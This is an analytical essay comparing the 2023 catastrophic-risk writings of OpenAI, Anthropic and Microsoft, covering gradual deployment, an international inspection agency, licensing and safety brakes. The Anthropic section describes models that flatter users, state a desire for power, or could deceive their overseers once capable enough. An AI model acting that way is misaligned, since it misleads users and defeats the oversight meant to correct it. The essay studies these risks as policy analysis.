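# What OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft wrote about catastrophic AI risk in 2023

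## The four texts, their authors and the terms they use

Between February and May 2023, three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, published four texts on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and what companies and governments should do about them. OpenAI and Anthropic, both in San Francisco, build large language models, the programs behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Microsoft was OpenAI's main commercial partner. Companies seldom warn the public that their own work could do enormous harm, and these three kept building while they warned. People have since argued about how large the danger is, whether those who believe in it should be building the technology at all, what sort of institution could control it, and how far the companies kept to what they had written.

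### The documents

The earliest of the four texts is *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI published it on its website on 24 February, and it is called the February post here. It is a blog post of about 1,500 words for the general public, mostly about principles and intentions, with little technical detail. Altman showed a draft to outsiders first, and the post thanks Brad Smith and Kevin Scott, two senior Microsoft executives, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, so people at both of the other companies read it before the public did. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that had been warning about AI for years, also reviewed the draft. He later published his objections in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, next to parts of the draft and the final wording. The post is still online,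 but on 28 October 2025 OpenAI added a notice, visible in Longterm Wiki's copy of *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, that its description of the company's structure is out of date.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), or Core Views, followed on 8 March. It is about 6,500 words long, including footnotes, and no individual signed it. Anthropic explained that it had preferred to publish research, under the motto "show, don't tell", but that more people were now noticing the progress of AI and it seemed time to set out its opinions and strategy. Much of the essay describes research programs in enough detail to interest other researchers. Anthropic also wrote for AI companies, policymakers and civil society, and asked them to put serious effort into planning for very powerful AI.

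OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), the May post, on 22 May. Altman wrote it with two of OpenAI's other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. It is the shortest of the four texts, at about 820 words, and they presented it as "initial thinking". They named no audience, but their proposals depend on governments and rival developers, who were presumably the readers they most wanted.

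Microsoft's *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023), here called the Blueprint, appeared three days later. It is a 42-page white paper with a foreword by Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president. The first part makes five proposals for law and regulation, and the second describes how Microsoft supervises its own AI work. Microsoft wrote the Blueprint partly in reply to a White House request for safety commitments. It was plainly meant for officials and legislators, and it even suggests which federal office might issue guidance to agencies buying AI systems.

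### The events around them

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025), it soon became the fastest growing technology product in history. Within a few months, legislatures were discussing AI. OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, came out on 14 March 2023, six days after Core Views. OpenAI reported "human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks" in the part of the announcement that the software developer Simon Willison (2023) quoted that day. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, said that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before release. OpenAI therefore already had a stronger model than any his readers had used when he wrote the February post.

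Later in March more than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed an open letter from another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, calling for a six-month pause on developing the largest models. Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that few people at the leading AI companies signed it. In May Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, met President Biden and Vice President Harris to discuss regulation. On 16 May (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2023), Altman appeared before one of the committee's subcommittees and proposed licences for the most powerful models. On 19 May Google published its own policy agenda, which Walker (2023) introduced in *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress* and Microsoft cited in the Blueprint. The May post and the Blueprint both appeared the following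 week, within ten days of the hearing.

A one-sentence statement followed on 30 May. The statement, quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), was that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed, including Altman, Sutskever and Amodei. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) also lists Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, so senior people from all three companies signed. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose that he had wanted something short enough to unite experts who disagreed about specific risks and remedies. It did unite them, but because the statement was so short, a signature reveals very little about what the signer wanted anyone to do. The four longer texts are much better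 evidence of that.

### How the companies were connected

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, 2021 and January 2023, a month before the February post. OpenAI (2023) and Microsoft (2023) both announced the third as a multiyear, multibillion-dollar investment.

The Blueprint describes a supercomputer that Microsoft built just west of Des Moines, Iowa, for OpenAI's exclusive use. It had more than 285,000 processor cores and more than 10,000 graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. OpenAI's staff in San Francisco used it to develop GPT-4. The finished model ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, and Microsoft sold its own customers access to it.

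Altman told the Senate that Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and did not control the company, which answered to a nonprofit. He also said that OpenAI gave the weights of its most powerful models (the numbers that make up a trained model) to no outside organization except Microsoft. Microsoft was OpenAI's investor, its supplier and a reseller of its product when it endorsed Altman's licensing proposal in the Blueprint. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the proposal was sound than agreement between two unconnected companies would be.

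Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Contrary Research reports that Dario had been OpenAI's vice president of research and Daniela its vice president of safety and policy. Core Views adds that in 2019 several members of the future founding team worked out "scaling laws", formulas for how a model improves as its developers make it larger and train it on more data. The same team then led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Anthropic's confidence that AI would advance quickly came in large part from this work at OpenAI, which helps explain why the two companies' texts share that premise.

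### Terms

A model is a very large set of numbers, and a training run is the process that sets them. In an explainer on the US Department of Energy's website, OpenAI (2023) divided this process into two stages. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous amount of data, and a language model essentially learns to predict the next word. After each error, the numbers are adjusted slightly. Altman compared the result to a phone's auto-complete, but far larger and more complex. In post-training, the developers alter the model's behavior, for instance by having people rate its answers and adjusting it toward the answers they prefer. A model that can do many different tasks after this training is called a foundation model, a term Microsoft used throughout the Blueprint.

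Compute is the amount of calculation that all this takes, counted in arithmetic operations. Anthropic estimated that compute grew by a factor of about 250 from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and guessed that it grew by another factor of 50 between GPT-3 and the best models of 2023. Together, these figures imply growth by a factor of roughly 12,500 since GPT-2, a 2019 model.

Compute matters for regulation because developers have to arrange the chips, buildings and electricity in advance, whereas nobody knows for sure what a model can do until it exists. In the February post, Altman wrote that major governments should have "insight about training runs above a certain scale", and The Decoder used part of that phrase in its headline, *OpenAI's CEO says governments should be aware of AI training "above a certain scale"*. Microsoft was also willing to start with a compute threshold, but warned that it was an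 imperfect measure of ability and would probably not last.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Anthropic wrote of "frontier" systems, and Microsoft wrote of "highly capable AI models", meaning the small number at or beyond the existing limits of capability. The models that qualify change as the technology advances. GPT-4 was a frontier model in May 2023 but has long since stopped being one.

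Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a level of ability that no model had reached when the companies wrote. In the February post OpenAI defined it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Brockman and Sutskever had defined it more precisely in *The OpenAI Mission* in 2019, when OpenAI set up its profit-making arm, as automated systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". One could try to check the older definition job by job, but it is harder to say what would settle whether a system is "generally smarter". Anthropic's Core Views uses "transformative AI" and "human-level" performance, which are not much sharper.

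The May post describes superintelligence as future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". There is no agreed point at which AGI becomes superintelligence, and Altman had written in February that the first AGI would be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". The distinction still matters for reading OpenAI, because the May post proposes international controls for systems far more capable than those of 2023. It describes the risks of the models of that time as comparable with those of other internet technologies.

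Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Altman's draft of the February post, which Soares reproduced, defined it similarly, as "models that reliably follow their users' intentions", but Altman cut the definition before publication. What developers and users intend can conflict, as when a user wants help with a weapon and the developer forbids it. OpenAI's explainer describes aligning models to "human values and preferences", which is a different and broader target.

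Anthropic used chess to explain why alignment might become harder as systems improve. A grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but a novice cannot spot a grandmaster's. People overseeing a system much more competent than themselves would be in the novice's position, and they might not find out in time if its goals conflicted with theirs. Anthropic called this the technical alignment problem.

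A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale. An existential risk is a risk to the survival of humanity or to its whole future. Every existential risk is catastrophic, but humanity could recover from some catastrophes. If an AI system brought down a country's electricity grid for a month, for example, many people could die, but humanity would recover. The statement of 30 May uses the word "extinction", which is narrower than "existential risk" because humanity could survive and still lose its future for good, such as under a tyranny that nobody could ever remove.

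The companies used these words loosely. OpenAI wrote about "existential" risk in both of its posts but did not define it in either. Anthropic mostly wrote "catastrophic", and Microsoft's closest term was "large-scale harm", which it applied to AI systems that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supplies.

### The four texts side by side

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which comes up in the remedies below, inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Another remedy, the "safety brake", is Microsoft's term for a built-in way to detect unintended behavior in an AI system that runs critical infrastructure and switch the system off.

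| Text | Main danger | Main remedy | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February post | Misuse, drastic accidents and social disruption; later, a misaligned superintelligent system | Release stronger systems gradually and learn from each; outside audits | OpenAI and other AGI developers, with governments informed of large training runs |
| Anthropic, Core Views | Powerful systems that nobody knows how to train to behave reliably; competitive races | Safety research on frontier models, planned for easy and hard versions of the problem | Anthropic and other researchers, with public and private support |
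| OpenAI, May post | Existential risk from superintelligence | Coordination among leading developers; an international inspectorate like the IAEA; research on making superintelligence safe | Leading developers first, then national governments and an international authority |
| Microsoft, the Blueprint | Loss of human control over AI in critical infrastructure; misuse of highly capable models | Safety brakes; licences for powerful models and the data centers that run them | Governments, through new laws and a new regulator |

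## OpenAI: release AGI step by step, and put superintelligence under an international agency

In OpenAI's February post, Altman explained that the company intended to reach AGI by releasing stronger and stronger systems and learning from each one. In the May post, he, Brockman and Sutskever wrote about the much more capable systems they expected to follow AGI, and proposed an international agency to inspect whoever built them.

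### The argument for gradual deployment

Altman began with OpenAI's hopes that AGI would increase abundance, speed up the world economy, help scientists make discoveries and let everyone get help with almost any cognitive task. Altman wrote that because the upside was so great, it was neither possible nor desirable to stop development forever. He was ruling out a permanent ban but not a pause, and further down he wrote that slowing down at critical moments would probably be important.

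If nobody is going to stop AGI for good, people have to work out how to develop it, and Altman doubted that they could do this by planning in advance. He wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, and that ideas that seem right in theory often work out strangely in practice. His footnotes gave two examples from OpenAI's own history. Its founders had not expected the scale of models to matter as much as it did, and when they saw that it did, they also realized that a nonprofit could never raise enough money. They had also believed at first that they should release everything they made, and later decided that this was wrong. Both were large misjudgments, and they give some support to his distrust of planning in advance.

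OpenAI would therefore release weaker systems first, see what happened and correct its mistakes before the systems became dangerous. Altman wanted to minimize "one shot to get it right" scenarios. OpenAI argued that a gradual transition would also give people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and pass regulation, and to work out what they wanted from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". Altman also expected wider use to do good by spreading power and bringing in more people with new ideas.

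AGI could arrive soon or late, and what researchers call the "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it, could then be slow or fast. Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early arrival and a slow takeoff. A slow takeoff would give researchers more time to solve safety problems by experiment. Altman thought an early arrival would make coordination easier and leave less of a "compute overhang". For example, if developers stopped work for ten years while chipmakers kept improving their chips, whoever started again could use ten years of better hardware all at once, and the ability of AI systems might jump. If developers use the hardware as it arrives, no such stockpile builds up.

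That part of the argument is convenient for a company that wanted to move quickly anyway, though that doesn't make it wrong. But it depends on the supply of chips growing at about the same rate whatever AI developers do. If their success leads manufacturers to make many more chips, an early start could add to the hardware that Altman was worried about.

Gradual deployment also requires each model to be a decent guide to the next. A company can choose when to release a model, but it can't make capabilities rise smoothly. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) describes two possibilities. If AGI arrives in one sudden step, developers can only rehearse for it, and they have to treat weak systems with much more caution than those systems seem to need, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it at first withheld GPT-2 for fear of malicious use. If AGI is instead one point in a long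 series, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI had come to believe the second, and conceded that observers judged the release of ChatGPT as a setback or a learning opportunity depending on which one they expected. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but credited it with leading OpenAI to its strategy.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI whom the company had thanked in the May post, disputed the 2025 account. Fortune (2025) reported that he accused OpenAI of rewriting its history and thought its new position favored releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

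The February post gives a reason to think gradual deployment would not be enough. Altman thought an AGI able to accelerate its own progress could cause major changes surprisingly quickly. Even if the transition began slowly, OpenAI expected it "to happen pretty quickly in the final stages". Developers would then have little time to release a system, watch it and fix problems, so gradual deployment would help least when the systems were most dangerous. Altman proposed that developers coordinate to slow down at "critical junctures", but he didn't explain how. OpenAI took up that question in its May post.

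### How Altman described the danger

Altman wrote that AGI would come with "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". He noted that some people in the field considered the risks of AGI and its successors fictitious. OpenAI hoped they were right, but intended to "operate as if these risks are existential".

This is a promise about how OpenAI will act. Altman gave no probability, and someone who put the chance of disaster at 1% could have written the same sentence as someone who put it at 50%. Readers can judge OpenAI's decisions by whether they look like those of a company that believes humanity's future could be at stake.

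Altman warned that, in the longer term, "a misaligned superintelligent AGI could cause grievous harm to the world", and that an autocratic regime "with a decisive superintelligence lead" could do the same. Fear of misalignment is a reason to slow down, but fear of an autocracy getting there first is a reason to hurry. Altman did not rank the two dangers or explain what OpenAI would do if it had to choose between slowing down and hurrying.

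Altman ended by calling the move to superintelligence perhaps the most important project in human history, with "boundless downside and boundless upside". This phrase can't help anyone decide whether to go ahead, because if both sides really are boundless, we can't subtract one from the other.

### The measures in the February post

OpenAI could take some of the steps Altman listed by itself. It would become more cautious as its systems approached AGI, more so than many users would like. It would also develop new alignment techniques and tests to show when existing ones were failing. In the short term, OpenAI planned to use AI to help people evaluate the outputs of more complex models, and in the longer term to help find better alignment techniques. Altman did not see safety and capability as separate subjects, since OpenAI had done its best safety work with its most capable models. He still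 wanted "the ratio of safety progress to capability progress" to rise, but he offered no way to measure either, so it is hard to see how anyone could tell whether it was rising.

Altman thought it important that developers like OpenAI submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and he promised more detail later in 2023. He wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run, decide that a model was safe to release, or withdraw a model from use. He also wanted major governments to know about large training runs.

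OpenAI was more tentative about two further measures. It wrote that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before starting to train a system, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit the growth of the compute they used for new models. These two measures would have constrained OpenAI the most. A review before training might prevent a dangerous model from being built. If auditors only examine the finished model, someone could steal it or it could do damage inside the company before they begin. A limit on compute would slow down all frontier development.

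Governments can get insight into training runs only if large runs are hard to hide, and Altman thought they were. In the post's first footnote, he listed this among several "gifts": building AGI seemed to take so much compute that nobody could do it without the rest of the world finding out. Another gift was the success of language models, which could learn from what people had written and from the preferences they expressed. Researchers had once imagined AGI emerging instead from programs that competed with one another and evolved in ways nobody could really observe. Much of what OpenAI proposed in May depends on the footnote's point about compute.

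### The company structure behind the promises

Altman also wrote that OpenAI had organized itself to resist the temptation to take risks for money. It relied on a nonprofit that governed the company, a cap on investors' returns, and a Charter clause about helping other developers instead of racing them.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing, so it created a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, to raise the money (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors. Anything beyond the cap would belong to the nonprofit.

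In Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023), two months after the February post, Sutskever compared OpenAI's debt to its investors and employees to a bond. An ordinary company owes its shareholders part of its profits for as long as it exists, but OpenAI's debt was finite, and once OpenAI had paid it off, it would become a nonprofit again. He thought this could happen around the time AI became capable enough to disrupt the economy severely.

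Altman also gave the cap a safety purpose. Without it, he wrote, OpenAI might have an incentive to pursue value without bound "and risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". But until investors had earned enough to come near the cap, which was many times their money, they would want more revenue just as investors in any other company do. A rule change also loosened the cap. According to The Economist's *Non-profit motives* (November 2023), the limit of 100 times was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate it would double roughly every four years.

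The nonprofit's control was potentially a much stronger safeguard. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) explains that the nonprofit owned a small company that ran the partnership and also managed the operating company beneath it, of which Microsoft owned 49%. The three law scholars inferred from a tax filing that the nonprofit's ownership interest was half or less. The nonprofit was in charge because investors had accepted agreements that gave it the right to manage. The operating company warned investors that it might never make a profit and had no obligation to, and that they would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

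Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in OpenAI, and only those without stakes could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. VentureBeat reported in November 2023 that the six-member board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. That decision would affect Microsoft, whose licence covered only technology that came before AGI. In the February post, Altman wrote that the nonprofit could cancel OpenAI's obligations to shareholders if safety required it.

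The arrangement depended on the directors being able to use these powers. They did not answer to shareholders, and The Economist called the board "answerable only to itself". Aprill and colleagues thought that even the most careful structure was useless if directors did not fulfill their duties to the charity. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned four days later.

The remaining safeguard was a clause in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for precautions, so it said it would stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first and start assisting it. As a typical trigger, it suggested that the other project would be more likely than not to succeed within two years.

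This is more definite than anything in either post, because it gives a probability and a time period. Still, OpenAI would have to judge for itself whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was, and a company in a race may not be the best judge of either. The Charter also says that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", since policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough, and that commitment would make it harder to step aside.

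Altman's February summary of the Charter clause was much narrower than the clause itself. His draft mentioned "assisting other organizations" instead of racing them, and the published post changed this to assisting them "to advance safety". Under the Charter, OpenAI would help the other project succeed in building AGI. In 2019 OpenAI had even said it was willing to merge with such an organization if its investors got nothing.

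OpenAI replaced the capped returns with conventional shares in October 2025 (OpenAI, *Our structure*). Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's new principles no longer included the promise to step aside.

### Coordination, inspection and research

In the May post, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that within ten years AI systems could conceivably exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of 2023. They thought society couldn't simply wait for harm and then respond, given "the possibility of existential risk", and compared superintelligence with nuclear energy and synthetic biology in this respect. They then set out three things they thought a good outcome would need.

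OpenAI first proposed that the leading developers coordinate to keep development safe and help society absorb the results. It suggested two ways to arrange this. Major governments could set up a joint project that included many of the existing efforts, or developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier AI capability to a certain rate per year, with a new international organization to back up the agreement. A joint project would remove its members' reason to cut corners to beat one another, while a yearly limit would leave them as rivals with less to gain from hurrying. OpenAI did not choose between the two options or suggest a rate.

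The yearly limit is on growth in capability, whereas in the February post Altman wrote about limiting the growth of compute. Capability is closer to what people fear, and limiting it would also cover improvements from better methods or data. But inspectors can measure compute, while capability has no agreed unit, so it is far from clear what it would mean for a model to become, say, 30% more capable in a year.

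OpenAI's leaders kept returning to these ideas. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that in October 2026 Altman told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. The Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026) summarized them as an agency like the IAEA, a merger of the leading laboratories, and a single company so far ahead that it could stop everyone else. Altman leaned toward the agency and opposed the single company. He also said that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while it waited for others to agree.

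On 30 November 2026, he and Brockman proposed a different kind of limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, one on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that they wanted AI laboratories to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

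The May post's best-known proposal is "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". Any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would come under an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a system and how they secured it. OpenAI thought tracking compute and energy use could "go a long way" toward making this practical. That argument depends on the point in Altman's February footnote. OpenAI wanted the agency to concentrate on existential risk and leave questions such as what an AI may say to individual countries.

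Their list of powers leaves out forbidding or stopping a training run, though it ends with "etc." and so was not meant to be complete. In February Altman had at least called for public standards on when a developer should stop one.

OpenAI suggested working toward the agency in stages. Companies could begin by voluntarily adopting some of the rules that such an agency might one day require, and individual countries could then put those rules into effect. The international agency would come last. This would let companies and countries act without waiting for a treaty. But during the voluntary stage, a careful company would have no protection against a careless one, and once a few countries had rules, a developer might be able to work somewhere else. The agency is meant to solve both problems, but they could persist until it is created.

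The third requirement was the technical ability to make a superintelligence safe. OpenAI gave this only two sentences, although the rest depends on it. It called the problem an open research question that it and others were putting a lot of effort into. Inspectors can check whether a developer has met a safety standard, but nobody can say what that standard should be without knowing how to make a superintelligence safe.

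### What the agency would leave alone, and who would have a say

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. They did not think the systems of 2023 needed such rules, and they feared that applying them to much weaker technology would "water down the focus" on superintelligence.

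There is a good argument for the exemption, because small developers can't afford heavy compliance work and an inspectorate that has to examine thousands of harmless models may miss the dangerous one. The exemption also suited OpenAI, since the systems it was selling would be regulated lightly and the strict international control it asked for would apply only to systems that nobody had built yet.

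Because no number or test fixed the exemption's upper limit, that limit rose as models improved. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) again separated ordinary AI from superintelligence, and called for minimal additional regulation for most developers and for almost all uses of AI at "around today's capability levels". OpenAI wrote that AI could by then outperform the smartest humans in some of the most challenging intellectual competitions, so "today's" systems were far stronger than those of May 2023.

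OpenAI called for "strong public oversight" of the governance of the most powerful systems and of decisions about deploying them. It wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds and defaults of AI systems, and users to have a lot of control within those wide bounds. OpenAI said it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for making these decisions, but planned to experiment with one. In February, Altman had similarly asked for "public consultation for major decisions" and a global conversation about how to govern AI and how to share its benefits and access to it fairly.

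### Why build it at all

In the May post, OpenAI gave two reasons for building superintelligence. First, the company believed that the technology would lead to a much better world, and that early examples were already visible in education, creative work and personal productivity. Second, it believed that trying to prevent superintelligence would be hard and "unintuitively risky", because the benefits were tremendous, the cost of building it fell every year, the number of developers was growing rapidly, and it was part of the path that technology was already on. OpenAI wrote that stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work.

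This reasoning is in tension with the proposal for an agency. The agency can find the projects it needs to inspect because they use so much compute and energy. If the cost keeps falling and more groups can afford to try, those projects become harder to find, and inspectors would eventually need something like the surveillance that OpenAI considered unworkable. An agency that watched only the largest projects would still be useful for some years, since the first superintelligence would probably come from one of them. But that only justifies controlling superintelligence for a limited period, and OpenAI did not discuss what should happen afterwards.

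### From February to May

| Subject | February post | May post |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in view | AGI, then its successors | Superintelligence |
| When they might come | Soon or far in the future | Conceivably within ten years, systems above expert level in most domains |
| Gradual deployment | The central policy | Not mentioned |
| Audits | Independent audits before release | An international authority that can require them |
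| Limit on growth | Of compute, by agreement among the most advanced developers | Of capability, at a yearly rate, with an international organization behind it |
| Role of governments | Insight into large training runs | Possibly a joint project; national rules, then an international authority |
| OpenAI's own structure | Nonprofit control, capped returns, the Charter clause | Not mentioned |
| Why not stop | The upside is too great | The upside, and the risk and difficulty of stopping |

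The biggest change is in who restrains the developers. In February Altman relied largely on OpenAI's own caution and structure, and governments mostly had to be well informed. In May OpenAI proposed letting outsiders inspect a company and restrict what it deployed. The May post still called for individual companies to meet "an extremely high standard of acting responsibly", but gave this only one sentence. The proposals don't contradict each other, since a company can release its current models gradually while it asks for an agency to oversee later ones. The difference may come more from the subject of each post than from anything OpenAI had learned, since three months is a short time for a real change of mind.

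Neither post sets a number for how large a training run, or how capable a system, should be before special rules apply. Altman wrote "above a certain scale" in February, and the May post uses the phrase "a certain capability (or resources like compute) threshold". A reader in 2023 could not have worked out from either post whether OpenAI's next model would qualify, though OpenAI may have had good reasons to leave the figure to governments or to wait until it knew more.

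Altman also named no evidence that would trigger a change of course. He came closest when he wrote that the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models could shift "at some point", for instance if releases helped malicious actors or accelerated an unsafe race. OpenAI would then "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". The draft had only "our plans", so the published promise is narrower and covers the release of models but not their development. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), likened OpenAI to an oil company that plans to behave well at some indefinite future time.

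OpenAI set no deadline for the voluntary stage, the national rules or the agency, which it thought the world would need "eventually". The ten years in the May post are a forecast. Altman did promise to write more about audits later in 2023.

More than three years later, the question of when to slow down was still open. In April 2026 Altman expected "periods" in which OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to solve serious problems before proceeding, but he did not say how anyone would recognize one. That September OpenAI said it would advocate international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop".

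## Anthropic: prepare for easy, hard and impossible versions of the safety problem

OpenAI planned to learn how to make AI safe by releasing it in steps, while Anthropic planned to learn mainly through research. Anthropic admitted in Core Views that it did not know whether making advanced AI safe would be easy, very difficult or impossible, and it wanted a research program that would be worth having in each case. The problem is urgent only if very capable AI is coming soon, so Anthropic began with a forecast.

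### From computing power to human-level AI

In the mid-2010s some of Anthropic's future founders noticed that larger AI systems were consistently smarter. They suspected that the total compute spent on training mattered most, and when they plotted it, they saw that the compute behind the largest models was growing tenfold every year. The scaling laws of 2019 turned this suspicion into formulas. Anthropic gave its numbers in a footnote:

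| Period | Growth in training compute | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | About 250 times | 8 |
| GPT-3 to the best models of 2023 | About 50 times (a guess) | 5.6 |
| The five years after March 2023 | About 1,000 times (expected) | 10 |

A thousandfold increase in five years is about fourfold a year. Anthropic's guess for the period since GPT-3, 50 times in a little under three years, is also roughly fourfold a year, so its forecast assumed that the recent pace would continue. The older trend of tenfold growth a year would have produced a 100,000-fold increase over the same five years.

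Anthropic expected a jump in capability "significantly larger" than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The jump would be about a quarter larger when measured in doublings of compute. Doublings are a useful unit because, under the scaling laws, a model's errors in predicting text shrink by roughly the same percentage each time compute doubles.

The scaling laws don't show whether a model that predicts text better will also be able to do an accountant's job. Anthropic based that step on its staff's experience of what GPT-2, GPT-3 and Claude could do. It wrote that another jump of this size "feels to many of us like it could result in human-level performance" on most tasks. Anthropic called this intuition, "albeit informed intuition", and said nearly all the internal disagreement was about this step.

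Anthropic concluded that the public facts supported a "greater than 10% likelihood" of broadly human-level AI within a decade. It based this on the differences in compute and performance between past models, the scaling laws, and trends in the cost of compute and in spending. The 10% is a minimum estimate of the chance that such AI will exist, not of a disaster. In the main text, Anthropic wrote that its people tended to think their whole picture of rapid progress was more likely than not to be correct, though their work may have biased them. The lower figure seems to be what they thought a skeptical outsider should accept.

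I think that lower figure was easy to defend.

The compute forecast covers five years and the probability covers ten, which leaves a lot of room for delay. If compute grows fourfold a year, even a tenfold overestimate would delay the same model by less than two years. Anthropic also left better algorithms out of the calculation, although it believed they were improving faster than Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Five years of improvement at only the Moore's law rate would be equivalent to having almost six times as much compute.

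Anthropic had other reasons to expect progress to continue. In 2019 its founders thought AI might stall on five problems: handling images as well as text, logical reasoning, speed of learning, carrying skills from one task to another, and long-term memory. By 2023 AI had overcome several of these "walls", including the first two. Training a model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider, so developers could afford to spend much more. AI was also beginning to help with AI research, which could speed up progress. Anthropic conceded that almost everyone who had made such claims for their own work had been wrong, "often laughably so". By January 2026 Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, thought its models were close to matching a human alignment researcher (Leike, *Alignment is not solved*, 2026).

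### Two sources of danger

Anthropic thought anyone who accepted the forecast could see two dangers by common sense. One was the technical alignment problem, which it illustrated with a chess novice who cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Developers correct a model by looking at what it does and training it to do something else. They can't do this reliably once they can no longer tell good behavior from bad. A catastrophe could then come from a system that strategically pursued dangerous goals, or from an innocent mistake in a high-stakes situation.

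The other danger was that rapid progress could disrupt society by upsetting employment, the economy and the balance of power within and between countries. Anthropic thought this disruption could be catastrophic in itself and would also make careful work harder. Companies or nations racing one another might deploy systems they didn't trust, and they would be most tempted to skip checks when the systems were becoming harder to evaluate.

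Anthropic did not think the models of 2023 were an imminent concern. These models already behaved in ways their developers had not intended, for example by flattering users or stating a desire for power. But Anthropic warned against assuming that the fixes for these faults would work on later ones, since some problems might appear only when a system was smart enough to understand its own situation and deceive people successfully.

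Altman had put deliberate misuse first in his list of dangers in February. Anthropic's two dangers do not include it, but the essay later names it as one of the main risks that would remain if alignment turned out to be easy.

### Three scenarios

In the optimistic scenario, developers already have most of the techniques they need. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Another is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's own method, which replaces much of the human rating with feedback from a model guided by written principles. If these are enough, there is very little chance of a catastrophic safety failure, and Anthropic's work matters much less. The company would help people get the benefits of AI sooner, and might turn to helping policymakers with problems such as shifts in international power.

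In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic expected safety research to make the most difference here. Researchers could keep improving techniques like Constitutional AI if the problem fell at the easier end of this scenario, but at the harder end their best hope might be to understand what happens inside a model.

In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system broadly more intelligent than people, or choose its values. Anthropic wrote that in that case "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". Its job would be to collect evidence that safety techniques could not work and to "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building such systems. If the problem were only nearly unsolvable, Anthropic might instead support a halt while researchers worked on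 it.

Anthropic is one of the few companies to have described circumstances in which nobody should build what it is trying to build. It gave no probabilities for the three scenarios. But because signs of a pessimistic or nearly pessimistic scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, it said it should always assume that it "still may be in such a scenario" until it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

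Anthropic assumes only that it may be in the pessimistic scenario, so it can go on building as long as it takes care and keeps looking for evidence. A company that assumed it *was* in that scenario would have to stop. Anthropic didn't define sufficient evidence or name a result that would lead it to sound the alarm. Naming one would be hard, since researchers who have failed for five years to make a system safe may be facing an impossible problem or one that takes ten years to solve. But without such a result, the company could always decide that the problem was difficult rather than impossible.

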